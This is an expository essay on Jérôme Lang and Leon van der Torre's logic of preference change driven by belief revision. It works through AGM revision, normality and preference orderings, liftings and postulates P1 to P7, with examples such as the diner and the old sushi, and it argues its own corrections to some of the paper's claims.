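# Jérôme Lang and Leon van der Torre on how preferences change when beliefs change

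## Belief revision and the kinds of preference change

Jérôme Lang and Leon van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* (2008) is a short paper in logic and artificial intelligence about how a rational agent's preferences change. In its main example, someone wants to eat from a plate of sushi, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants to. Their preference about this plate has changed, but they still like fresh sushi, as they did before the news, and would have turned down old fish all along. Lang and van der Torre argue that many changes of preference are like this, in that the agent's beliefs change and the new preference follows from the new beliefs together with unchanged likes and dislikes.

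Lang was then a computer scientist at the Université Paul Sabatier in Toulouse. Van der Torre worked at the University of Luxembourg and had written two papers on the logic of desires with Lang and Emil Weydert.

The work exists in three versions. The first, the eight-page *From belief change to preference change* (2007), appeared in the proceedings of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Formal Models of Belief Change in Rational Agents* (2007) describes the seminar, held from 26 to 30 August, as a meeting for researchers on belief change and on games who do not normally meet. On 3 July 2008, Lang and van der Torre had a twenty-minute slot in Amsterdam at LOFT, a conference series on logic, games and decisions. The second version, the five-page *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, came out later that month at the European Conference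 on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in Patras, Greece. Its abstract matches the one in the LOFT booklet, ILLC's *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory* (2008), almost word for word. A longer version followed in 2010 in Springer's volume of revised LOFT papers, where dblp's *8. LOFT 2008* lists it under a new title, *Preference Change Triggered by Belief Change*.

### The AGM theory of belief revision

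Lang and van der Torre took their method from AGM, the theory of belief change named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the field grew out of programmers' procedures for updating databases and out of philosophical work on rational belief change, notably Isaac Levi's in the 1970s.

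AGM represents an agent's beliefs by a *belief set*, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. Nobody believes every consequence of what they think, so Levi interpreted the belief set as what the agent is committed to believing.

Three operations act on a belief set K. *Expansion*, written K + p, adds the sentence p and all that then follows, and removes nothing. *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest. *Revision*, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever has to go for the result to be consistent. An equation that bears Levi's name builds revision out of the other two:

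K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

In words, the agent first gives up the belief that p is false and then adds p.

Suppose a diner believes that the fish arrived this morning and that fish which arrived this morning is fresh, and therefore believes that the fish is fresh. A waiter the diner trusts says that it is not fresh. Expansion, which only adds the new belief, would leave the diner with a contradiction. The diner must also give up the belief about the delivery, the rule linking delivery to freshness, or both, and logic alone does not determine which.

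AGM narrows the choice with *postulates*, conditions that any reasonable operation of change should meet. Success requires that the agent believe the new sentence after revising by it. Consistency requires that the new belief set contain no contradiction, unless the new sentence is itself contradictory. Others express minimal change, the idea that an agent should give up no more than it must. One of these, vacuity, requires that if p does not conflict with K, then K \* p is simply K + p, so the agent keeps every old belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision, because an agent may reasonably find some statements too implausible to accept from anyone.

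The postulates allow the diner to go either way. The outcome depends on a ranking that the agent already has when the news arrives. In 1988 the logician Adam Grove showed how to represent this ranking with possible worlds. A *world* assigns true or false to every basic proposition, and the agent ranks the worlds by how plausible it finds them, with ties allowed. Lang and van der Torre call such a ranking a *normality ordering*. The agent believes whatever is true in all of the most normal worlds. To revise by p, it considers only the worlds where p is true and believes whatever is true in all of the most normal of those. Grove proved that the revisions defined this way are exactly those that satisfy all the AGM postulates.

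Two basic propositions, "the fish arrived this morning" and "the fish is fresh", give the diner four worlds to rank by plausibility. The diner ranks the world where both are true highest. The waiter's remark rules out both worlds where the fish is fresh, which leaves two where it is not. If the diner finds it more plausible that the fish arrived before this morning than that it went off within hours, the diner gives up the belief that it arrived this morning and keeps the rule that fish delivered this morning is fresh. If the diner ranks those two worlds the other way round, the diner keeps the belief about the delivery and gives up the rule. If the two worlds tie, the diner gives up both beliefs.

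This recipe gives new beliefs but no new ranking, which an agent will need if it expects more news. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997 that revising by p should preserve the order among the worlds where p is true and the order among those where p is false, so that worlds in one group shift only relative to worlds in the other. Researchers still disagree widely about which shift is right.

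All of this assumes that the world does not change while the agent learns about it. If the world has changed, the agent needs a different operation, called *update*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an agent who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If the agent is told that there is a book on the table, it should revise its beliefs and conclude that there is no magazine. If it is told instead that someone has since put a book on the table, it should not draw that conclusion, because the magazine may have been there from the start and may still be there. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon made the difference explicit by attaching a time to each sentence. The old and new sentences together rule out the magazine only if they have the same time, as they do in revision but not in update.

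### Why study preference change

Preference change had been studied far less than belief change. Liu (2008), in *Changing for the Better*, a doctoral thesis on the logic of changing preferences, traces the omission to Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Von Wright chose to study a person's preferences on one occasion only, which left out change. In 2007, Lang and van der Torre offered another explanation, that researchers more or less agree on what belief change is but not on what preference change is.

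Lang and van der Torre's interest in preference change starts from games. What a rational player does depends on what the player believes and how much the player likes the possible consequences of each action. Both can change during the game. A poker player who wants to stay in a hand sees an opponent raise, infers that the opponent holds strong cards, and now wants to fold. A model that keeps the player's preference between staying in and folding fixed will mispredict the player's next move.

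Lang and van der Torre point out that one can reasonably describe how an agent's beliefs change without mentioning its preferences, but one usually cannot describe how its preferences change without mentioning its beliefs. This is because an agent's inputs come from the world or from other agents, by observation or communication, and bear mainly on what the agent believes. When such an input changes a preference, it often does so by changing a belief first. In the poker example, the raise gives the player information about the cards but does not change how much the player likes money.

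This claim is about what often happens, and Lang and van der Torre allow that inputs can affect preferences in other ways. They support it with examples, not a survey of cases. The first half of the asymmetry also applies only to rational agents. Wishful thinkers' beliefs depend on their preferences, and AGM does not model them.

The argument can help an agent's designer decide which part of the agent's state an input should change. Suppose the designer stores the attitude "wants this sushi" directly and overwrites it when the bad news arrives. The agent then has no record of why its attitude changed. If the waiter says the news was about another table, the designer needs a separate rule to restore the old attitude, and the agent's state doesn't determine whether it would accept a fresh plate tomorrow. If the designer instead stores one ranking of worlds by plausibility and another by desirability,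 the news changes only the plausibility ranking, and the agent works out its attitude to the plate from both rankings. The waiter's correction also changes only the plausibility ranking, and the agent wants the sushi again without a special rule. This design fails when an input changes what the agent likes, so the designer has to know which inputs do that.

### Four kinds of change

The 2007 abstract distinguishes at least four cases, in which preferences may change because the agent has learned a new fact, because the world has changed, because the agent itself has changed, or "per se". Most of the five examples in the 2008 paper fit easily into these cases.

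In the sushi example, the diner learns that the fish is old. The fish itself hasn't changed, so the news corrects a false belief, which makes this a revision in the AGM sense. Lang and van der Torre note that decision theorists are familiar with a numerical version of this pattern, in which new information changes the probabilities but not the value of each outcome, and so changes the expected value of an action.

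Lang and van der Torre illustrate a change in the world with someone who wants to take a walk on a nice afternoon, but loses the wish when it starts to rain. The person's earlier belief that it was dry was correct at the time, so the right operation on beliefs is an update. The effect on preferences is much the same as in the sushi example. Before and after the rain starts, the person ranks walking in sunshine above staying in, and staying in above walking in the rain. If it had instead been raining all day behind drawn curtains, the person would perform a revision on opening them, and would lose the wish to walk just as before.

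The mustard example, which Lang and van der Torre take from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, is about a change in the agent. Somebody grows tired of a favourite brand, A, and starts to prefer brand B. They have learned nothing new about either mustard, and the recipes are the same. Their taste has changed, and this changes how they rank worlds by desirability.

Change "per se" is the hardest kind to define, and the 2008 paper does not use the label. It does describe a process that fits, in which a new preference revises the old ones directly rather than through beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this can work within AGM. The sentences of the theory become comparisons such as "p is at least as good as q", and an agent adopts a preference by revising the theory with one of them. The closest example in the 2008 paper is the suggestion "Let's take a trip!", which comes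 from Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu. In their account, a command from an authority to bring about φ makes the agent prefer worlds where φ is true to worlds where it is false, and a suggestion has a similar but milder effect. Beliefs may still play a part in this example, because a friend who proposes a trip also reveals a wish to go, and that could be the whole reason the trip now looks attractive.

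### Where the boundaries lie

The remaining example can be classified in more than one way. Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality. Then she wins ten million dollars in a lottery, and quality now matters most to her. Lang and van der Torre take the example from Liu's thesis and say that its classification depends on whether the modeller counts the agent as part of the world.

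Suppose the modeller does, so that each world specifies how rich Alice is as well as which flat she gets. From the start, her ranking can then put the cheap flat above the good one among the worlds where she is poor, and the good one above the cheap one among those where she is rich. The lottery moves her from the first group of worlds to the second without changing the ranking, as in the rain example. If the worlds describe only flats, the ranking can't take her wealth into account. The cheap flat ranks first before the draw and the good flat ranks first afterwards, so the ranking itself has changed, and her case looks like the mustard example.

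The sushi example raises the same difficulty through what Lang and van der Torre call the granularity of the language, meaning how finely its basic propositions describe a situation. If the language has one proposition for eating and another for freshness, there are four worlds, and the diner can give them a single ranking that never has to change. Without the proposition about freshness, there are only two worlds, eating and not eating, and the diner, who preferred the first, now prefers the second. It is then impossible to express in this language that only a belief has changed, because the language has no proposition for freshness, which is what the belief is about.

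So the four kinds classify models at least as much as they classify events. This point can be taken further than Lang and van der Torre take it. If a modeller adds a proposition for "is tired of brand A", even the mustard example becomes a change in the world, with a fixed ranking that favours A in the worlds where the person is not yet tired of it and B in the others. By adding more propositions, a modeller could perhaps redescribe every change of preference as a change in the facts or in beliefs about them.

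However, each new proposition doubles the number of worlds, and the agent must rank all of them in advance. This is a mild assumption in the sushi example, since a diner who has never thought about old fish would still rank eating it last. It is much harder to believe in the mustard example, where the person would need to have already decided which brand to prefer after an unexpected change of taste.

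## How a preference is computed and how a new fact changes it

### Two rankings of the same worlds

Lang and van der Torre start from a fixed, finite list of basic propositions. The set W contains every world that the list allows, each exactly once. A model is a triple:

M = ⟨W, ≥N, ≥P⟩

Here ≥N is the normality ordering and ≥P is the *preference ordering*, which ranks the same worlds by how much the agent likes them. Both orderings are complete and allow ties. The notation w >N v means that w is strictly more normal than v, and w ~N v means that they are equally normal. The symbols >P and ~P work the same way for preference.

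In the sushi example, let e stand for "the diner eats the sushi" and f for "the fish is fresh". A negation sign applies only to the letter after it, so ¬ef is the world where the diner doesn't eat and the fish is fresh. Before the news, the two rankings are:

ef ~N ¬ef >N e¬f ~N ¬e¬f

ef >P ¬ef ~P ¬e¬f >P e¬f

The diner believes that the fish is fresh and has no belief about whether they will eat it. They like eating fresh sushi best and eating old sushi least. If they don't eat, they don't care whether the fish is fresh.

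The idea of giving an agent two separate rankings comes from Craig Boutilier's 1994 conference paper, *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory*. Boutilier's longer report of the same year, *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, gives reasons to use rankings instead of numbers. People who instruct an artificial agent can often say which of two outcomes they prefer, but may be unable to supply probabilities and utilities. Measuring a user's preferences fully on a numerical scale also takes at least as many questions as there are worlds.

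Rankings have a drawback, which Boutilier acknowledges. The scales for normality and desirability can't be compared, so the model can't represent whether a small loss of normality outweighs a large gain in desirability. For example, a diner in this model can't weigh a slight risk of food poisoning against a probable good meal. Lang and van der Torre instead have the agent consider only the most normal worlds of the relevant kind.

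The normality ordering also determines the agent's beliefs. N(ψ|φ), "normally ψ, given φ", is true when all the most normal φ-worlds are ψ-worlds. Without a condition, Nψ means that the agent believes ψ. The diner believes f, but believes neither e nor ¬e.

### From worlds to propositions

The preference ordering compares single worlds, but "the diner prefers eating to not eating" compares two sets of worlds. The set for e contains both ef, the diner's favourite world, and e¬f, the one they like least. A *lifting* is a rule for turning a ranking of worlds into a comparison of sets. There is no standard lifting, and Lang and van der Torre consider three. In each, X and Y are non-empty sets of worlds, and X ≫ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y.

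| Lifting | X ≫ Y holds when | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | every world in X is better than every world in Y | ∀w∈X ∀v∈Y: w >P v |
| Optimistic | the best worlds in X are better than the best in Y | ∃w∈X ∀v∈Y: w >P v |
| Pessimistic | the worst worlds in X are better than the worst in Y | ∀w∈X ∃v∈Y: w >P v |

Suppose the diner applied these rules to all four worlds, without using the normality ordering. They would prefer eating under the optimistic lifting, because ef is the best world, and not eating under the pessimistic lifting, because e¬f is the worst. Under the strong lifting they would have no preference. News about the fish could not change any of these results, because the preference ordering stays fixed. The model therefore needs the normality ordering to select the worlds to compare.

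If we compare all four worlds, we assume the diner has no idea whether the fish is fresh. The lifting then expresses the diner's attitude to this ignorance. An optimist judges each option by its best outcome and a pessimist by its worst. Boutilier's logic can express similar strategies, usually called maximax and maximin.

Lang and van der Torre reject a fourth lifting, which has two existential quantifiers:

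∃w∈X ∃v∈Y: w >P v

This requires only that some world in X be better than some world in Y, so Pφ and P¬φ can both be true. The diner who knows nothing about the fish would prefer eating, because ef is better than ¬ef, and would also prefer not eating, because ¬ef is better than e¬f. The other three liftings never hold in both directions.

A referee suggested to Lang and van der Torre that they combine the optimistic and pessimistic liftings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes a later rule of this kind, under which one set is at least as good as another if its best worlds are at least as good as the other's best and its worst are at least as good as the other's worst. Shi and Sun gave a complete set of axioms for this rule in 2021.

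### Which worlds to compare

There are two ways to use normality to narrow the sets before applying a lifting. Let MaxN(φ) be the set of most normal φ-worlds. Under the *Boutilier reading*, or B, the agent takes the most normal φ-worlds and splits them by whether ψ is true:

P(ψ|φ) holds when MaxN(φ) ∩ Mod(ψ) ≫ MaxN(φ) ∩ Mod(¬ψ)

Mod(ψ) is the set of all ψ-worlds. Under the *LTW reading*, the agent splits the φ-worlds first, and then takes the most normal worlds on each side:

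P(ψ|φ) holds when MaxN(φ ∧ ψ) ≫ MaxN(φ ∧ ¬ψ)

Combining the two readings with the three liftings gives six definitions of preference. Each can also be used to compare any two propositions. For instance, an agent prefers coffee to tea if it prefers having coffee under the condition φ that it has exactly one of them.

An example from Lang's slides *Logical representation of preference & nonmonotonic reasoning* shows how the readings can differ. A traveller has no plane tickets. They would like a ticket to Rome and would like a ticket to Amsterdam, but would not like to have both. The rankings are:

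neither >N Rome only ~N Amsterdam only >N both

Rome only ~P Amsterdam only >P neither >P both

The LTW reading gives the traveller the same three attitudes as in the story. The most normal world with a Rome ticket is "Rome only", and the most normal world without one is "neither". The traveller likes "Rome only" better, and so prefers to have a Rome ticket. The same reasoning gives a preference for an Amsterdam ticket. For the preference about having both tickets, the two worlds compared are "both" and "neither". The traveller likes "neither" better, and so prefers not to have both.

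Under the Boutilier reading, the traveller considers only the most normal world overall, "neither". The traveller has no Rome ticket in that world, so one of the two sets is empty and the traveller has no preference about Rome. In general, an agent under this reading has no unconditional preference about anything it believes true or false, which is awkward for a theory of desire because people often want things they believe they lack.

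Lang's slides also contain a variant in which the agent desires ψ if ψ is true in the best of the most normal worlds. The only most normal world is "neither", which leads to the stranger result that the traveller would desire not to have a Rome ticket simply because they believe they don't have one. The 2008 definition avoids this by requiring both sets to be non-empty.

The LTW reading can also give surprising results, because the most normal ψ-worlds may differ from the most normal ¬ψ-worlds in more than ψ. For a homeowner with fire insurance, the most normal worlds with a payout are ones where the house has burned down, and the most normal worlds without a payout are ones where it hasn't. Under the LTW reading, the homeowner therefore prefers no payout, but given a fire, prefers a payout. Under a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") comparison, which holds the fire fixed, the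 homeowner would prefer the payout in both cases. Lang and van der Torre mention this kind of preference as an alternative worth considering.

The two readings coincide when the agent, given φ, believes neither ψ nor ¬ψ:

¬N(ψ|φ) ∧ ¬N(¬ψ|φ)

The most normal φ-worlds then include both ψ-worlds and ¬ψ-worlds, so both readings give the same two sets. This often holds when ψ is an action the agent is still deciding on, such as eating the sushi.

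The LTW reading is named after Lang, van der Torre and Weydert, who presented it in *Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires* (2003). They kept Boutilier's two orderings but interpreted desires differently, using the optimistic lifting. The title refers to the unstated assumptions about what is normal behind a plain statement of desire. When the traveller says "I would like a ticket to Rome", they assume that they have no ticket to Amsterdam.

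A 2002 paper by the same three authors derives a preference ordering from a list of desires. It treats each desire as a gain in utility if the agent fulfils it and a loss if the agent doesn't, then adds up the gains and losses for each world and ranks the worlds by their totals. Lang cites this work as a response to the "drowning effect", a problem for simpler logics of conditional desire.

Suppose someone wants coffee after dinner, but not if there are no cigarettes, and also wants dessert. In the simpler logics, a desire constrains only the best after-dinner worlds, and those contain cigarettes. Once the cigarettes run out, nothing follows about dessert, even though cigarettes are irrelevant to it. If each desire contributes its own gain or loss, a world with dessert is still preferred to an otherwise identical world without it. This problem doesn't arise in the 2008 paper, which takes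 a complete preference ordering as given.

### How a new fact reorders the worlds

When the agent learns α, only the normality ordering changes:

M \* α = ⟨W, ≥N\*α, ≥P⟩

The new ordering ≥N\*α comes from a *revision function*, a rule that takes any normality ordering and any new fact and returns a normality ordering. Lang and van der Torre do not choose a single function. They list conditions that a function may satisfy:

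- *Acceptance*: if α is possible, all the most normal worlds after the revision are α-worlds.
- *Positive uniformity*: any two α-worlds keep their order relative to each other.
- *Negative uniformity*: any two ¬α-worlds keep their order relative to each other.
- *Weak responsiveness*: if an α-world was at least as normal as a ¬α-world, it still is.
- *Strong responsiveness*: if an α-world was at least as normal as a ¬α-world, it is now strictly more normal.
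- *Stability*: if the agent already believed α, the ordering does not change at all.
- *Top-stability*: if the agent already believed α, the set of most normal worlds does not change.

Acceptance corresponds to AGM's success postulate. The two uniformity conditions are CR1 and CR2 from Darwiche and Pearl's *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (1997). Darwiche and Pearl introduced these and two other conditions because revisions that satisfy AGM can produce unreasonable results when an agent performs several in a row.

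In Lang and van der Torre's model, these conditions can matter after a single revision. AGM determines which worlds rank highest after the revision, and an unconditional preference under the Boutilier reading depends only on those worlds. Under the LTW reading, the agent may also have to compare lower-ranked worlds, as the traveller does, and AGM does not determine their order.

Lang and van der Torre state that positive uniformity and weak responsiveness imply top-stability, but this also requires acceptance. Without acceptance, a ¬α-world could rise to tie with the worlds at the top. Weak responsiveness is not needed, because acceptance keeps every ¬α-world off the top and positive uniformity keeps the same α-worlds there.

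Strong responsiveness conflicts with stability. Suppose the traveller ranks "Rome only" and "Amsterdam only" equally and already believes that they have no Amsterdam ticket. They then check a drawer and confirm it. Strong responsiveness requires "Rome only" to move ahead because it fits the new evidence, but stability requires the tie to remain.

*Lexicographic revision* moves all α-worlds above all ¬α-worlds and keeps the old order within each group. It satisfies every condition on the list except stability. *Drastic revision* also moves the α-worlds to the top in their old order, but makes all the ¬α-worlds tie. It therefore fails negative uniformity as well as stability.

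After the traveller checks the drawer, the two functions give different orderings:

Lexicographic: neither >N Rome only >N Amsterdam only >N both

Drastic: neither >N Rome only >N Amsterdam only ~N both

Under lexicographic revision with the LTW reading, the traveller still wants an Amsterdam ticket, because "Amsterdam only" is better than "neither". Under drastic revision, "both" becomes as normal as "Amsterdam only", so the traveller must consider it too. An optimistic traveller still wants the ticket, but a pessimistic one now prefers not to have it. Confirming something the pessimistic traveller already believed has reversed their preference, because drastic revision erased the information that having both tickets would be more unusual than having one.

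Negative uniformity prevents this kind of loss, but Darwiche and Pearl's approach has problems of its own. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* describes it as the dominant approach despite well-documented shortcomings, and proves that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates conflict with Rohit Parikh's axiom of relevance. Roughly, Parikh's axiom requires that news about one subject leave beliefs about unrelated subjects unchanged. Anyone who considers that axiom essential has reason to doubt results that depend on all of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates.

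The lexicographic construction can also be applied to the preference ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *radical preference upgrade* and presents it as part of van Benthem and Liu's logic of direct preference change. If a diner upgraded by ¬e, perhaps on a doctor's orders, the two worlds where they don't eat would move above the two where they do. The diner would then turn down the sushi whatever they believed about the fish. Changing the normality ordering instead leaves the diner's liking for fresh sushi intact.

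### The sushi example worked through

Before the news, the most normal worlds are ef and ¬ef. The diner believes neither e nor ¬e, so both readings compare {ef} with {¬ef}. Since each set contains one world, all three liftings simply compare how much the diner likes those two worlds. Because ef >P ¬ef, Pe holds under all six definitions, meaning the diner prefers to eat.

Then the diner learns ¬f. By acceptance, only ¬f-worlds can be at the top. The two ¬f-worlds were tied, so by positive uniformity they stay tied, and both are at the top. By negative uniformity, the two f-worlds also stay tied. This leaves only one possible ordering:

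e¬f ~N ¬e¬f >N ef ~N ¬ef

Drastic revision gives the same ordering here because the f-worlds were already tied, although it fails negative uniformity in general. The preference ordering is still ef >P ¬ef ~P ¬e¬f >P e¬f. The comparison is now between {e¬f} and {¬e¬f}. Since ¬e¬f >P e¬f, P¬e holds, again under all six definitions.

If the waiter then takes the news back, revising by f restores the original normality ordering in the same way, and with it Pe.

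The first model already contained the diner's new preference in conditional form. Before the diner learned that the fish was old, the most normal ¬f-worlds were e¬f and ¬e¬f, so P(¬e|¬f) was true, meaning that the diner preferred not to eat if the fish was old. Under the Boutilier reading, an agent prefers ψ after learning a possible α exactly when P(ψ|α) was true beforehand, provided the revision function satisfies acceptance and positive uniformity. These two conditions ensure that the most normal worlds after learning α are the α-worlds that were most normal before.

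With the LTW reading and lexicographic revision, the same equivalence holds as long as α is compatible with both ψ and ¬ψ. It can fail when α settles whether ψ is true. For example, P(e|e) is never true, because conditioning on e leaves no ¬e worlds to compare with the e worlds. But a diner who learns that they are eating the sushi (e) can still prefer eating it to not eating it.

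## Which preferences survive new information

In the sushi example, a new fact reverses a preference, but many facts should not have this effect. Lang and van der Torre propose eight postulates, P1 to P8, describing cases where a preference should survive new information. For each postulate, they look for a revision function, a lifting and a reading that together guarantee it.

In the postulates, [\*α]Pβ means that after learning α, the agent prefers β to not-β. In the preface to the 2010 volume, the chairs of the ILLC conference sort the postulates into two groups. P1 to P4 are about learning that a wish is met or unmet, wholly or in part, and P5 to P8 are about learning something the agent already suspected.

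The statements below follow the 2008 paper. Some need correcting, and the corrections come from checking the paper's claims against small models, not from Lang and van der Torre.

### Wishes that are met or unmet

P1: Pα → [\*α]Pα

P2: Pα → [\*¬α]Pα

According to P1, an agent who prefers α still prefers it after learning that α is true, and according to P2, the agent also still prefers it after learning that α is false.

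Both postulates hold under the LTW reading, with any lifting, if the revision function satisfies positive and negative uniformity. In the proof of P1, the agent compares the most normal α-worlds with the most normal ¬α-worlds. Positive uniformity preserves the order among the α-worlds, so the most normal of them stay the same, and negative uniformity does the same for the ¬α-worlds. The preference ordering is also unchanged, so the comparison gives the same result. For P2, the two uniformity conditions swap roles.

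Drastic revision, which makes all the worlds that conflict with the news tie, can break P1. Lang and van der Torre show this with abstract letters, but a story about weekend work fits their rankings. Let p stand for "the employee works this weekend" and q for "the employee gets weekend pay":

pq >N ¬p¬q >N p¬q >N ¬pq

¬pq >P pq >P ¬p¬q >P p¬q

The employee would most like to be paid for staying at home, but considers that the least plausible outcome. The most normal world without work is one without pay, so the employee prefers to work. Then the manager confirms the shift, and the employee revises drastically by p:

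pq >N p¬q >N ¬pq ~N ¬p¬q

The two worlds without work now tie, so the employee has to consider both. An optimistic employee compares working for pay with the better of the two, which is being paid to stay at home, and now prefers not to work. Under the strong lifting, the employee has no preference.

Lang and van der Torre call both uniformity conditions necessary for P1, but under the pessimistic lifting, drastic revision always satisfies P1 even though it violates negative uniformity. It can only add worlds to the ¬α side, and extra worlds can't improve the worst case there, so a pessimistic employee still wants to work. Drastic revision always satisfies P2 under the optimistic lifting, but not under the pessimistic one. The pessimistic traveller who stopped wanting an Amsterdam ticket after checking the drawer is a counterexample.

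Under the Boutilier reading, P1 and P2 fail for every revision function that satisfies acceptance. Once the agent learns α, no ¬α-worlds remain at the top for comparison, so the preference no longer holds.

Whether this counts against the Boutilier reading depends on what a preference is for. If a preference is for guiding a choice, it has no further use once the matter is settled. But someone who wanted a job and got it would normally say that they still prefer having it, and P1 captures that use of the word.

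### Wishes that are partly met or unmet

P3: Pα ∧ ¬N(¬β|¬α) → [\*(α ∨ β)]Pα

Here the agent wants α and learns that at least one of α and β is true. The condition ¬N(¬β|¬α) requires β to be true in at least one of the most normal ¬α-worlds.

The traveller from the previous section shows why P3 needs this condition. They want a ticket to Rome because the most normal alternative is having no ticket. Suppose they learn that they have a ticket to Rome or to Amsterdam, and revise lexicographically. The most normal alternative to a Rome ticket is now an Amsterdam ticket, which they like just as much, so they no longer prefer the Rome ticket. P3 does not apply because β, having an Amsterdam ticket, was false in the most normal world without a Rome ticket.

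When the condition is met, P3 holds under the LTW reading for the strong and optimistic liftings. The news rules out only worlds where α and β are both false, so all the α-worlds remain and the most normal of them stay the same. Some of the most normal ¬α-worlds also remain, so the comparison gains no new ¬α-worlds, though it may lose some. Under both liftings, removing worlds from the less preferred side can't undo the preference.

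Under the pessimistic lifting, new information can reverse a preference. Suppose a different traveller, a pessimist, likes Amsterdam better than Rome but wants the Rome ticket because without it they might have no ticket at all. If they learn that they have at least one of the two tickets, they would rather not have the Rome ticket, because then they must have the Amsterdam one.

P4 is meant to be the mirror image of P3. The agent learns ¬α ∨ β, which rules out the α-worlds where β is false. The 2008 paper prints it as:

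Pα ∧ ¬N(β|α) → [\*(¬α ∨ β)]Pα

This can't be right, because the sushi example is a counterexample. Let α be "the diner eats" and β be "the fish is old". The diner wants to eat and does not believe that the fish would be old if they ate it, so the printed condition holds. Now a waiter tells them that either they won't eat or the fish is old. Lexicographic revision moves the world where they eat fresh fish to the bottom:

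¬ef >N e¬f ~N ¬e¬f >N ef

The most normal world where the diner eats is now one where the fish is old, so the diner prefers not to eat. P4 as printed would require the diner to still prefer eating the sushi.

The condition that mirrors P3 is ¬N(¬β|α), which requires β to be true in at least one of the most normal α-worlds. The corrected postulate is:

P4: Pα ∧ ¬N(¬β|α) → [\*(¬α ∨ β)]Pα

This time the preferred side may lose worlds. The preference still holds under the strong and pessimistic liftings, but it may fail under the optimistic one, because the lost worlds may include the best one on that side.

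The printed proof of P3 also has a gap. It relies on weak responsiveness, which allows a strict lead to shrink to a tie. Suppose a third traveller would most like to have no ticket, then only a Rome ticket, then only an Amsterdam ticket, and would least like to have both. Their rankings before and after learning that they have at least one ticket are:

Before: Rome only >N Amsterdam only >N neither >N both

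After: Rome only >N Amsterdam only ~N neither >N both

This change satisfies acceptance, both uniformity conditions and weak responsiveness. At first the traveller wants the Rome ticket because the alternative is Amsterdam. Afterwards "neither" is an alternative again, and an optimist no longer wants the Rome ticket.

This would be a strange way to revise, because learning that they have a ticket makes having none more plausible relative to having only an Amsterdam ticket. Another of Darwiche and Pearl's conditions, CR3, rules it out by requiring that an α-world that was strictly more normal than a ¬α-world stay strictly more normal after the agent learns α. Adding CR3 repairs the proofs of P3 and P4, which then no longer need negative uniformity. Lexicographic and drastic revision both satisfy CR3.

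Under the Boutilier reading, P3 holds for the strong and optimistic liftings, given acceptance and positive uniformity. Lang and van der Torre say that it fails, because the ¬α-worlds may disappear from the top, but P3's condition prevents this. A preference for α under that reading requires some ¬α-worlds at the top initially, and the condition guarantees that at least one of them fits the news. Acceptance and positive uniformity then keep that world at the top.

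### News the agent already believed

P5: Nα ∧ Pβ → [\*α]Pβ

Under P5, an agent's preferences do not change when it learns something it already believed. Lang and van der Torre discuss P5 under the heading "Preference change implies surprise".

P5 holds under the Boutilier reading if the revision function satisfies top-stability, because an unconditional preference depends only on the most normal worlds, and the new information does not change these. Under the LTW reading, Lang and van der Torre assume full stability, which leaves the entire normality ordering unchanged.

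Lexicographic revision is not stable, and under the LTW reading it can reverse a preference without any surprise. Their counterexample uses the employee's preferences again, with a slightly different normality ordering:

pq >N p¬q >N ¬p¬q >N ¬pq

¬pq >P pq >P ¬p¬q >P p¬q

The employee expects to work and to be paid. Without work there would normally be no pay, so they prefer to work. Then the payroll office confirms that they will get weekend pay, which they already believed. Lexicographic revision by q gives:

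pq >N ¬pq >N p¬q >N ¬p¬q

The most normal world without work is now ¬pq, where the employee is paid for staying at home. They like that world best, so they now prefer not to work. Each comparison is between just two worlds, one on each side, so all three liftings give the same result.

The employee mistakenly took "you will be paid" to hold even if they stayed at home. A payroll office would rarely mean that. Lexicographic revision ranks every world with pay, however far-fetched it was before, as more plausible than every world without pay.

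Other revision functions change the ordering less. *Extending the Harper Identity to Iterated Belief Change* (2018) names two of them alongside lexicographic revision. Boutilier's *natural revision* moves only the most normal α-worlds to the top and leaves the rest of the ordering alone. It satisfies stability, so the employee still wants to work. *Restrained revision*, due to Booth and Meyer, does the same but also breaks ties in favour of α-worlds. The employee's ordering has no ties, so restrained revision gives the same result as natural revision.

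An example from *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023) helps show a drawback of stability. Bruno believes that his cat is outside, hears meowing, and then finds that the cat is not outside. He should still believe that he heard meowing. But if he starts with all worlds equally plausible and uses natural revision, he loses that belief when he learns that the cat is not outside. Hearing the meowing again before then would not have helped, because evidence for something the agent already believes has no effect under a stable function.

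Lexicographic revision preserves Bruno's belief about the meowing but reverses the employee's preference. Restrained revision gives the sensible answer in both cases, but it doesn't satisfy P5 in general, because breaking a tie can also reverse a preference. A pessimistic employee who had considered pay and no pay equally plausible if they didn't work would again change their mind when payroll confirmed the pay.

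Another way to save the idea behind P5 is to restrict it:

P6: N(α|β) ∧ N(α|¬β) ∧ Pβ → [\*α]Pβ

P7: Nα ∧ ¬Nβ ∧ ¬N¬β ∧ Pβ → [\*α]Pβ

P6 requires the agent to expect α whether or not β is true. The employee did not expect to be paid without working, so P6 does not apply. Under the LTW reading, Lang and van der Torre derive P6 from positive uniformity and weak responsiveness, but their proof has the same gap as their proof of P3. CR3 closes the gap and makes weak responsiveness unnecessary.

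P7 requires that the agent believe α and have no belief about β, such as when β is an action it hasn't decided on yet. The diner who believes the fish is fresh and hasn't decided whether to eat it will still want to eat it after hearing that it is fresh.

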